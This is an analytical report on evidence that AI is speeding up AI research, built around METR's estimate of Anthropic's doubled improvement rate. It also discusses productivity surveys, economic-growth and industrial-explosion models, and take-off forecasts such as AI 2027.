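The figure of 1.9 is the ratio of a later slope to an earlier one. Researchers plot each model's score against its date and fit a straight line, whose slope is the number of points it rises each year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread that redraws METR's graph in several ways, gives a slope of about 29 points a year for the period since October 2025. The earlier slope must therefore be about 15 points a year.

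A company releases only a few leading models a year, so one unusual score can noticeably change the slope of a trend line. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the analysis was done. An estimate of 1.1 would mean very little acceleration.

The apparent acceleration depends as much on the baseline as on the recent scores. If Anthropic's earlier models had improved by 20 points a year instead of 15, the recent pace would be only 1.45 times the earlier one. METR acknowledges reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. When it included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If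 the earlier figures are too low, part of the apparent acceleration is an error in the baseline.

Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it added newer models that the public can't use. The Indian Express lists three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Including them makes the estimate more current, as long as all the models are dated in the same way. Suppose a company usually tests a finished model for two months before releasing it. If researchers date old models by their release and new ones by the end of training, the new ones will seem to be two months ahead of schedule, which is worth 2.5 points at the old pace.

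The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, so METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and warns that the index may overstate the overall improvement. The index could also understate it, since it has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If the pace of progress has doubled, an 80% share means it would have risen to only 1.2 times its earlier level without AI. AI has then made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, rather than twice as fast. With the same share, METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speedup implies a speedup from AI of roughly 1.2 to 2.1.

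METR is confident that the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute, didn't cause the acceleration. The pseudonymous LessWrong user nostalgebraist offers another in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, arguing that Anthropic may have repeated something OpenAI did a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. If Anthropic began training reasoning models on a large scale later than OpenAI, the same change in method could explain both accelerations.

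Epoch AI's data support part of this argument. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score by any company on Epoch AI's index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tests how well several curves predict scores they weren't fitted to. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, with one line for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused this speed-up, so a company's progress can double in speed and stay that fast without much help from AI.

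Industry-wide growth can also accelerate when no individual company's growth does. Todd describes this effect in AI companies' revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

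METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but thinks AI's contribution has grown since then. Its judgement deserves some weight because it had access to data on reasoning training that outsiders lack. But nostalgebraist's explanation fits the public scores about as well, so the 80% figure is much less certain than the finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster.

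### Was Claude Mythos a one-off jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, about two months after Opus 4.6. Todd estimated that the gain on Anthropic's index amounted to about six months of progress in 2.2 months. Anthropic's earlier models had been improving by 13.6 points a year, and the company calculated that Mythos was 5.8 points above that trend.

At first this looked like a one-time jump rather than a lasting change. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after announcing Mythos, was only about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. If AI had made Anthropic's research much faster by then, the company's other new models should have benefited too. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was a much larger model. Training an unusually large model brings forward a gain that would otherwise come later, and a company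 can't keep increasing size at that rate.

The later models make it hard to attribute the whole speed-up to one jump. Adding a single gain of 5.8 points to the old pace of 15 points a year would give about 21 points in a year, or 1.4 times the old pace. The recent trend is 29 points a year. Subtracting the jump leaves about 23, still roughly 1.5 times the old pace. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a large jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a jump with no change in the underlying pace, but the unreleased models don't fit that account.

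Mythos also cannot have started the acceleration that METR dates to October 2025, because it appeared months later. If its help with research mattered, the effect should show up mainly in models that Anthropic developed after its staff began using it, and there are only a few of those so far.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2024. The amount had stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Claude now writes much of the code, while engineers direct and review its work. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of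 code and not its quality.

Even so, Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure implies that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. A simple version of the calculation treats coding and other work as two inputs with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If coding has half the weight and other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If coding has a third of the weight, output doubles. Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half of it is padding, the two multipliers fall to 2 and about 1.6. Kwa describes the conclusion as a personal view and says that others at METR disagree.

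### Why twelvefold productivity may mean much less

Anthropic's employees report even larger gains. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company surveyed 132 engineers in August 2025, who said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude. The Indian Express reports that by October 2026, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with the model Mythos 5.

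METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little thought. Employees may also count work they would never have done by hand. If AI helps an employee make a chart in one hour instead of ten, the employee is ten times as fast at making charts, but the company gains little if nobody needed the chart.

Even if the answers were accurate, progress would not speed up by the same factor. Suppose AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at writing code, which used to take 40% of their time, and no faster at anything else. Work that took 100 hours now takes about 63, so each researcher gets about 1.6 times as much done. Research also needs compute. If the stock of chips is fixed, labour has one-third of the weight and compute two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, and the elasticity is again 1, research effort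 rises by only about 17%.

If the staff were 12 times as fast at everything, research effort would rise 2.3-fold under the same assumptions. A 1.7-fold acceleration would require labour to be about five times as productive. METR's estimate and the employees' answers can therefore both be roughly right only if the employees' gains extend well beyond coding.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition for such claims. AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance and have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The author thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that level, and would expect powerful AI much sooner if they had.

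METR had already criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, a public document on the dangers of Anthropic's models. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were not detailed enough, and their framing could have influenced the answers. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the other evidence was not public.

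### The developer trial

METR distrusts surveys partly because of its own experiment. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

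The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the programmers used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were far weaker than today's agents, and people who know a project very well have the least to gain from help. METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) describes newer data on how AI accelerates developers. That month, Amy Deng of METR tried to put an upper limit on the gains by analysing 5,305 records of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The trial is still relevant because skilled people misjudged even whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down. But it gives no reason to think they would now overestimate the effect by the same proportion, so it can't be used to convert a reported twelvefold gain into a true one.

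### What Anthropic disclosed in August

In its next Risk Report, in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also saw a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible.

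METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The numbers are almost the same, but "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds more reassuring than 1.97. METR's overall conclusion was that the public version understated the acceleration, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

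The difference could also affect safety decisions. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

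### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

No outside group has published a comparable assessment of another company. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028. That goal is poor evidence of how much AI helps today, but OpenAI and Google have also released some data on how their staff use AI.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. His central claim is that real work inside the two companies is much messier than test tasks, and that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of it. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizons had implied, so the gap between tests and real work was widening.

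Naam's evidence is compatible with METR's finding about Anthropic, which covers only well-specified tasks. Models could be improving rapidly at problems with clear answers and more slowly at everything else. Naam's evidence matters more for the next stage of the loop, because AI can't take over whole research projects if it does well only on well-specified tasks. Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released similarly detailed data, so it isn't clear whether the gap is as wide at Anthropic.

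Counting discoveries is a way to look for a speed-up without relying on benchmarks or employees' opinions. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a METR research note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examine public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security for signs that language models have increased the rate. These records measure finished results, but they reflect people's choices as well as AI's ability. If more people start using AI to look for software flaws, the count will rise even if the models stay the same. Faster discovery in mathematics also may not speed up AI research, because AI researchers have to wait for experiments too.

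### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In September 2026, before METR published its assessment, Naam argued that the self-improvement loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. A rough calculation suggests that METR's doubling does not refute this.

Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a gain of about 15% in research productivity per point on Epoch AI's index, so a loop 5 to 10 times weaker would add 1.5% to 3% per point. The table shows the total gain over 29 points for different gains per point. At the recent pace, 29 points is about a year's progress for Anthropic, if its index has a similar scale to Epoch AI's.

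| Gain in research productivity per point | Productivity after 29 points |
|---|---|
| 1.5% (a tenth of the threshold) | 1.5 times |
| 3% (a fifth of the threshold) | 2.4 times |
| 9% (from engineers' reports) | 12 times |
| 15% (the threshold) | 58 times |

If AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, the loop is within Naam's range. The effect on research may be somewhat larger, because part of the progress comes from additional compute, which AI researchers don't speed up. If compute supplied half of the earlier progress and kept contributing at the same rate, software research would now be about 2.1 times as fast as without AI's help, which is still within the range. A much stronger loop would be plausible only if the employees' twelvefold figure were roughly correct.

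The calculation leaves out the help researchers got from AI before October 2025, and it relies on METR's uncertain figure of 80%. It also averages over the past year, whereas Cunningham and colleagues found that the gain per point was rising. METR heard that AI still speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Since most of the possible speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks, a loop that is several times too weak today might not stay that way.

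A doubling of the pace also doesn't show that the pace is still rising, as it would have to in an intelligence explosion. Suppose Anthropic's progress has run at a constant 1.9 times the old pace for a year, or has instead risen steadily from 1.5 times to 2.3 times. Either way, the total gain is 29 points, and even halfway through the year, when the scores differ most, they are only about 1.5 points apart. That is slightly less than the 1.6 to 1.7 points dprkay found between pairs of models that seem to be versions of the same one, so the index can't yet distinguish a steady new pace from one that keeps rising. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

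The doubling also doesn't show what would happen if the stock of chips were fixed, as in a software intelligence explosion. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, though no faster than before, and some of the new methods may have worked only because of that growth.

The difference between a steady pace and a rising one soon becomes large. If progress stays at twice the old pace, ten years' worth will take five years. If the pace instead doubles every year, to four times the old pace in the second year and eight times in the third, the same progress will take two and a half years.

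## How fast would smarter software change the physical economy?

If an AI company improved its software a thousandfold in a year, the world would still start the next year with much the same power stations, factories and hospitals. AI's abilities could therefore take off quickly while most of their effects arrived slowly. How long the delay lasts depends on how soon AI can speed up physical production and how readily people let it.

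### Software, chip design and chip factories

Davidson and colleagues, writing for Forethought, describe three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI: writing better software, researching better chips, and working with robots to build more chips. For each loop, they estimate *r*, the returns to research effort, and the chance that the loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. They leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

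| Loop | Estimated *r* | Chance of acceleration | What each round has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1 | 50% | experiments and training runs |
| Chip technology | about 4, perhaps less | 65% | manufacturing the new chips, sometimes with new machines |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | building robots, factories and power supplies |

The high value for chip technology reflects the industry's history. Thorstad's figures for 1971 to 2014 imply that research effort rose about eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, while hardware capacity doubled about 21 times, roughly five doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort. Davidson and colleagues also start from 5. They lower it to 3 because human thought is only about 60% of what goes into chip research, then double it to 6 because better chips allow more capable models as well as more copies. They then reduce it to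 about 4 because the easiest improvements are running out. Some experts think today's kind of chip is close to its fundamental limits, which could lower the figure further.

AI will probably automate the loops in the order the table lists them. Software and chip design are done on a computer, but building a chip factory also requires robots that can do physical work. The delays get longer in the same order, and they are longest for the loops most likely to accelerate. Training runs take months, but a better chip helps only after a factory has made it and a data centre has installed it, and new chip-printing machines could take decades to design.

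The loops reinforce one another, and Davidson and colleagues add their values of *r* together. If software had an *r* of only 0.8, its progress would slow, but a contribution of 0.5 from chip technology would bring the total to 1.3. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops. If software alone didn't produce an acceleration, the combined loops could therefore still produce one later, over years instead of months. The loops could also all fail for the same reason, for example if extra intelligence helped research very little.

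### When research in one industry helps the others

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe a model that extends these loops to the whole economy. Better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve both software and the next chips. Those advances also raise output in other industries, and the extra income pays for more research and more computers.

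Growth in the model becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if each dollar spent on running AI eventually produces more than a dollar of output. Whether this happens depends on the share of national income that goes to workers, how quickly research gets harder in each field, and the share of tasks AI performs in each sector. If AI performed the same share of tasks in every sector, growth would become explosive above 13%. At 8%, growth would be twice as fast as before but steady.

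The threshold is lower when AI does the right tasks, which is why the simulation by Davidson and colleagues can reach infinite output within six years even though AI does only 5% of the work outside software research.

Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods. This is partly because chip research has faced much milder diminishing returns than other fields. Its benefits also spread further, since a chip that is twice as good doubles the AI workforce in every industry, whereas a better furniture factory mainly makes furniture cheaper.

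The 13% threshold and the six-year date both depend on the model's generous assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, which means that tasks AI can't speed up never put a ceiling on total output. Suppose AI supplies a million times as much work as people did on 5% of tasks, and people carry on with the other 95% as before. At an elasticity of 1, output doubles. At 0.5, it rises by at most about 5%, however much work AI does. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, though they find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

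An economy only just above the threshold might still take many decades to reach the steep part of the curve. The model's condition also doesn't include the physical obstacles to building more computers.

### Robots that build robots

Adding machines raises output little if nobody is available to operate them. If AI could operate machines as well as people can, robots and factories could build more robots and factories, and production would no longer depend on the size of the human workforce. Writers call the resulting growth an industrial explosion.

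Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review economists' models of this process and find that automating production has a more certain effect on growth than automating research, which may be hard to divide among many AIs. When machines can do all the work of making machines, growth depends on how many copies a machine can make in a year. If each machine makes one copy a year, after allowing for wear, the number of machines doubles every year, even without new inventions. If the designs also improve, each doubling takes less time.

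*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from standard models of economic growth. In these models, an economy usually can't manufacture workers. When AI removes that limit, doubling all the inputs doubles output even with existing technology, and the larger workforce also produces new ideas. But the paper also cites research on the importance of institutions, which suggests that a larger workforce might not be enough.

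*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could expand if machines did all the work. Binder starts with official tables showing what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017, then replaces the workers with robots and computers while keeping that year's production methods. In this model, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half of output went to consumption instead of expansion, it would double every 20 months.

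Today's economy grows far more slowly partly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces. Most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, since there aren't enough workers to staff many more factories. Robots would make expansion very profitable. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of robots, factories and power stations. Binder also models the transition from today's economy, in which total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Annual robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Software could become superhuman within months at the start of this process, and the take-off might still count as slow by Christiano's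 economic test.

The robot figure looks especially ambitious. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output has doubled about every three years on average. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let robot joints move slowly and accurately, currently limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times current output, so current output must be about 17,000. Going from 17,000 to 20 million would take ten doublings, or thirty years at the average pace for all robots. To do it in four years, output would have to double roughly every five months.

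Many useful robots wouldn't be humanoid, and Binder expects human-level AI to attract far more investment than the industry gets now. Gear suppliers would respond to the demand. But even with more investment, new factories would take time to build, and Epoch AI expects that delay to keep production close to its current trend at first.

### Would the economy run out of materials?

Minerals and land can't multiply as robots can. Trammell and Korinek show how much this matters in a model where other inputs can partly replace natural resources. Suppose technology improves by 1% a year. If machines and buildings account for a third of production, and labour and land are fixed, output grows by about 1.5% a year. If robots replace labour, so that only a 5% share for land remains fixed, output grows by 20% a year and doubles in under four years. The fixed supply of land keeps growth from accelerating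 without limit, but growth is still more than ten times as fast as when labour was also fixed.

A resource that nothing could replace would eventually stop growth, but Trammell and Korinek don't expect growth to reach such a limit in the foreseeable future. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which the Earth receives it from the sun.

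Binder makes a similar argument using the industry tables. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in mineral prices would slow the whole economy only a little. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

Physical scarcity therefore looks like a weak reason to expect slow growth over the first few doublings. The speed of extraction may be a bigger constraint, since opening a mine takes time even when there is plenty of copper in the ground.

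### The case for slow adoption

The best-known argument against rapid economic change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but they call it "normal" because they think its effects, like those of earlier technologies, will depend on people and institutions that change slowly. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects the economic change to take decades.

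Narayanan and Kapoor explain the delay in more detail in a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. A new ability first has to become a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and finally organisations and laws have to adapt. The last stage can take longest because it often requires many parties to agree. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

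They also argue that AI often speeds up parts of a job that aren't causing the delay. Earlier technologies have already made many routine steps efficient, so the remaining delays tend to come from regulation and other outside constraints. In competitive fields, greater productivity may not benefit society. If lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as many documents, the case may not end any sooner.

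On this view, recursive self-improvement wouldn't change much, because an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. That is a better argument against rapid economic change than against a rapid rise in AI's abilities. The software loop would still need chips and data, but it could run inside a few companies, so slow adoption by hospitals and courts wouldn't stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

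Binder replies that AI able to do a whole job would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, because an employer could give it a task without redesigning the business around a new tool. A few extra years of adoption would only postpone the industrial explosion. Regulation would also slow adoption, but Binder doubts that every country would keep refusing to allow automated factories. A country that allowed them would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

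The comparison with skilled workers is persuasive for work that a company can do on its own premises, but less so where someone has to be legally responsible for the result. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, old computer systems and political opposition among the obstacles that competitive pressure may not remove. An industrial explosion could avoid some of these, because it depends on construction, machining and assembly, not on whether AI replaces doctors or lawyers. But mines, power lines and factories also need permits.

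Slow institutions could also make fast technology more disruptive. In a thought experiment, Forethought compresses the technological change of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb then comes only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. For decision-makers, it would be like living through the original century while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. Real progress would be faster in computer science than in drug development, so a government could also face new software-based threats years before its citizens saw much benefit in medicine.

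### What adoption and growth figures show

Whether AI is spreading quickly depends on the measure. According to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in Shimabukuro (2026), 88% of organisations have adopted AI. Generative AI, which produces text and images, reached 53% of adults within three years of ChatGPT's launch, spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

Regular use is much less common. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI every day and 6% used agents. Narayanan and Kapoor consider figures on regular use more informative than the number of people with access. They note that almost a year after ChatGPT's reasoning models came out, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. The share using them rose sharply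 when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, which suggests that better products can remove some delays quickly.

According to Deccan Herald's *AI adoption*, 80% of firms in a large survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American economics organisation, said AI had made no difference to their productivity or employment. In late 2025, 38% of employees told the pollster Gallup that their workplace had adopted AI, almost the same share as three months earlier. Even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called the spread of AI surprisingly slow.

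Large gains in AI ability have so far had little visible effect on national output, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Derek Thompson, an American journalist, notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, economic growth in the United States was average and unemployment was below 5%. Over roughly that period, AI went from completing tasks that take people minutes to completing tasks that take them many hours.

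These figures don't test Binder's argument, which applies only once AI can do all the work people do. Since a half-automated job still needs an employee, partial automation may be a poor guide to the effects of full automation. Binder similarly criticises a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add only about 1% to American GDP over a decade for essentially assuming that AI stays as capable as it was in 2023.

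An industrial explosion might also be slow to show up in growth figures. Binder expects investors to start by outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheap, and factories might hire more people while the robots to replace them were still being built.

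## How fast do forecasters now expect take-off to be?

Most published forecasts give a date for some kind of AI, not the length of the take-off that follows. A forecaster can move their date for the automation of AI research from 2030 to 2027 and still expect superintelligence two years after it. In November 2026 several prominent forecasters brought their dates forward sharply, mainly because METR had reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Some of them also expect the take-off to last months, but they have much less evidence for that.

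### Davidson's compute-centric model

In January 2023 Tom Davidson published a simulation of how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He compared AI systems by the compute needed to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, he estimated that the more capable AI would need between 10 and a billion times as much compute, most likely about 10,000 times. In the simulation, the transition takes about three years because investors spend more on chips and AI takes over more of the research. AI far beyond human ability follows within another year.

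A rough calculation shows why the last part of take-off is so fast. Suppose that by the time human-level AI arrives, doubling the efficiency of software takes 4 million years of researchers' work, a hundred times as much as when Davidson wrote. A developer might run 100 million AI researchers on a tenth of its training chips. If they could all work in parallel, they could do that much work in a few weeks.

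When Astral Codex Ten tried other settings, the intelligence explosion disappeared if extra researchers hardly helped or if bottlenecks dominated. Most other changes only moved its date. Davidson's dates now look wrong. He expected AI to be able to do every job in about 2043 and investment to surge around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten already considered far too late. These errors don't test the three-year estimate, because the three years begin only when AI can do 20% of jobs.

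### The AI 2027 forecast, step by step

The best-known forecast of a hard take-off is *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the next few years of AI. The forecast starts in March 2027, when a "superhuman coder" arrives in the story. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best programmer. The company can also run 30 copies of it for each of its researchers, using 5% of its compute.

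Three more milestones follow. A superhuman AI researcher has the same advantages in all of AI research, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better still, and superintelligence has a similar lead in every intellectual task. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would take without AI's help or more chips, and how much AI would speed up the work.

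| Milestone | Software progress is faster by | Human-only time to next milestone | Median date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

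The forecast therefore fits 118 years of human research into 13 months. The speed-up of 5 already allows for bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that writing code would become about 100 times as fast, but that researchers would still have to discuss what to try next and wait for experiments to run. The figure of 25 is based mostly on AI researchers' answers to questions about hypothetical situations.

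Four years of work would take almost ten months at 5 times the human pace and about two months at 25 times. AI improves along the way, so the true figure lies in between. If the speed-up grows by the same percentage with each year's worth of progress, the three steps take 4.8, 3.6 and 1.9 months, or about ten months in all, which is close to the story's nine. The median forecast is longer because the simulation draws its inputs from very wide ranges, and a slow draw adds far more time than a fast one saves.

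The ranges are widest for the last two steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the final step runs from 2.4 years of human research to a million years. If that step needed 950 years of human research instead of 95, it would take about a year and a half instead of two months. At least a tenth of the simulated take-offs hadn't reached superintelligence by 2100. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

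Not everyone on the AI 2027 team expected events to move as fast as in the story. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

### How the forecast has held up

AI 2027's early predictions did well, though they were also the easiest to check. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put real progress about a month behind the scenario in September 2025. According to Second Thoughts, the AI 2027 team later estimated that overall progress was running at 65% of the predicted pace, but that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. Much of the 65% came from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI companies' revenue stood at 80% of the prediction and later overtook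 it.

The team, now called the AI Futures Project, had also revised its model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it estimated that AI would speed up research less before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made only a slight further change.

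METR's report suggested the opposite. The team estimates from it that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, a level the story reaches five months later. Even the team's most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November.

On another measure, AI is far behind the AI 2027 scenario. After adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, Naam calculates that AI completes real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability. The task lengths in AI 2027 are more than 100 times greater. Those lengths refer to METR-style test tasks, and AI 2027 predicted that real work would be harder, but Naam says people had anticipated only a roughly tenfold gap.

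AI might still speed up research a good deal by helping people with many short tasks, long before it can finish a project alone. In that case, a 1.7-fold speed-up would be weaker evidence that the superhuman coder is close than it is in the story, where the two arrive at about the same time. The take-off forecast is still untested because it starts in March 2027.

### The update of November 2026

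Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They say AI will have reached that level when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best humans without AI. Lifland's own previous median forecast was about 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
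|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how productive AI makes them | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the earlier model in which AI's speed-up is now 1.7-fold | February 2027 |

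The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. They depend mainly on METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures and reports from AI companies' employees, so an error in one of these could shift several dates together.

The February date is the most fragile because it comes from the small fraction of simulated histories in which AI was already speeding up progress this much, and those histories tend to be extreme in other ways. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. The low end of METR's range would also mean that AI is speeding up progress only about 1.2-fold today. Todd noted in spring 2026 that the AI Futures Project's model, with Kokotajlo's median settings, put take-off about two years after the speed-up reaches that level.

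The update is mostly about when AI research will be automated. Its main evidence on the length of take-off is its forecasters' estimates, ranging from 35% to 65%, of the chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A forecaster who gives such odds and expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 must think the next step is quite likely to take less than a year. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors.

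### Christiano's new forecast

Paul Christiano, who had been the main defender of a gradual take-off, has changed his mind. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarised Christiano's forecast for advanced AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. Christiano said the most obvious error in his past predictions was expecting slower progress.

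These are personal judgements. In three public lectures that month, he said that nobody has a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events for calculating the risk of AI taking over (Christiano, 2026).

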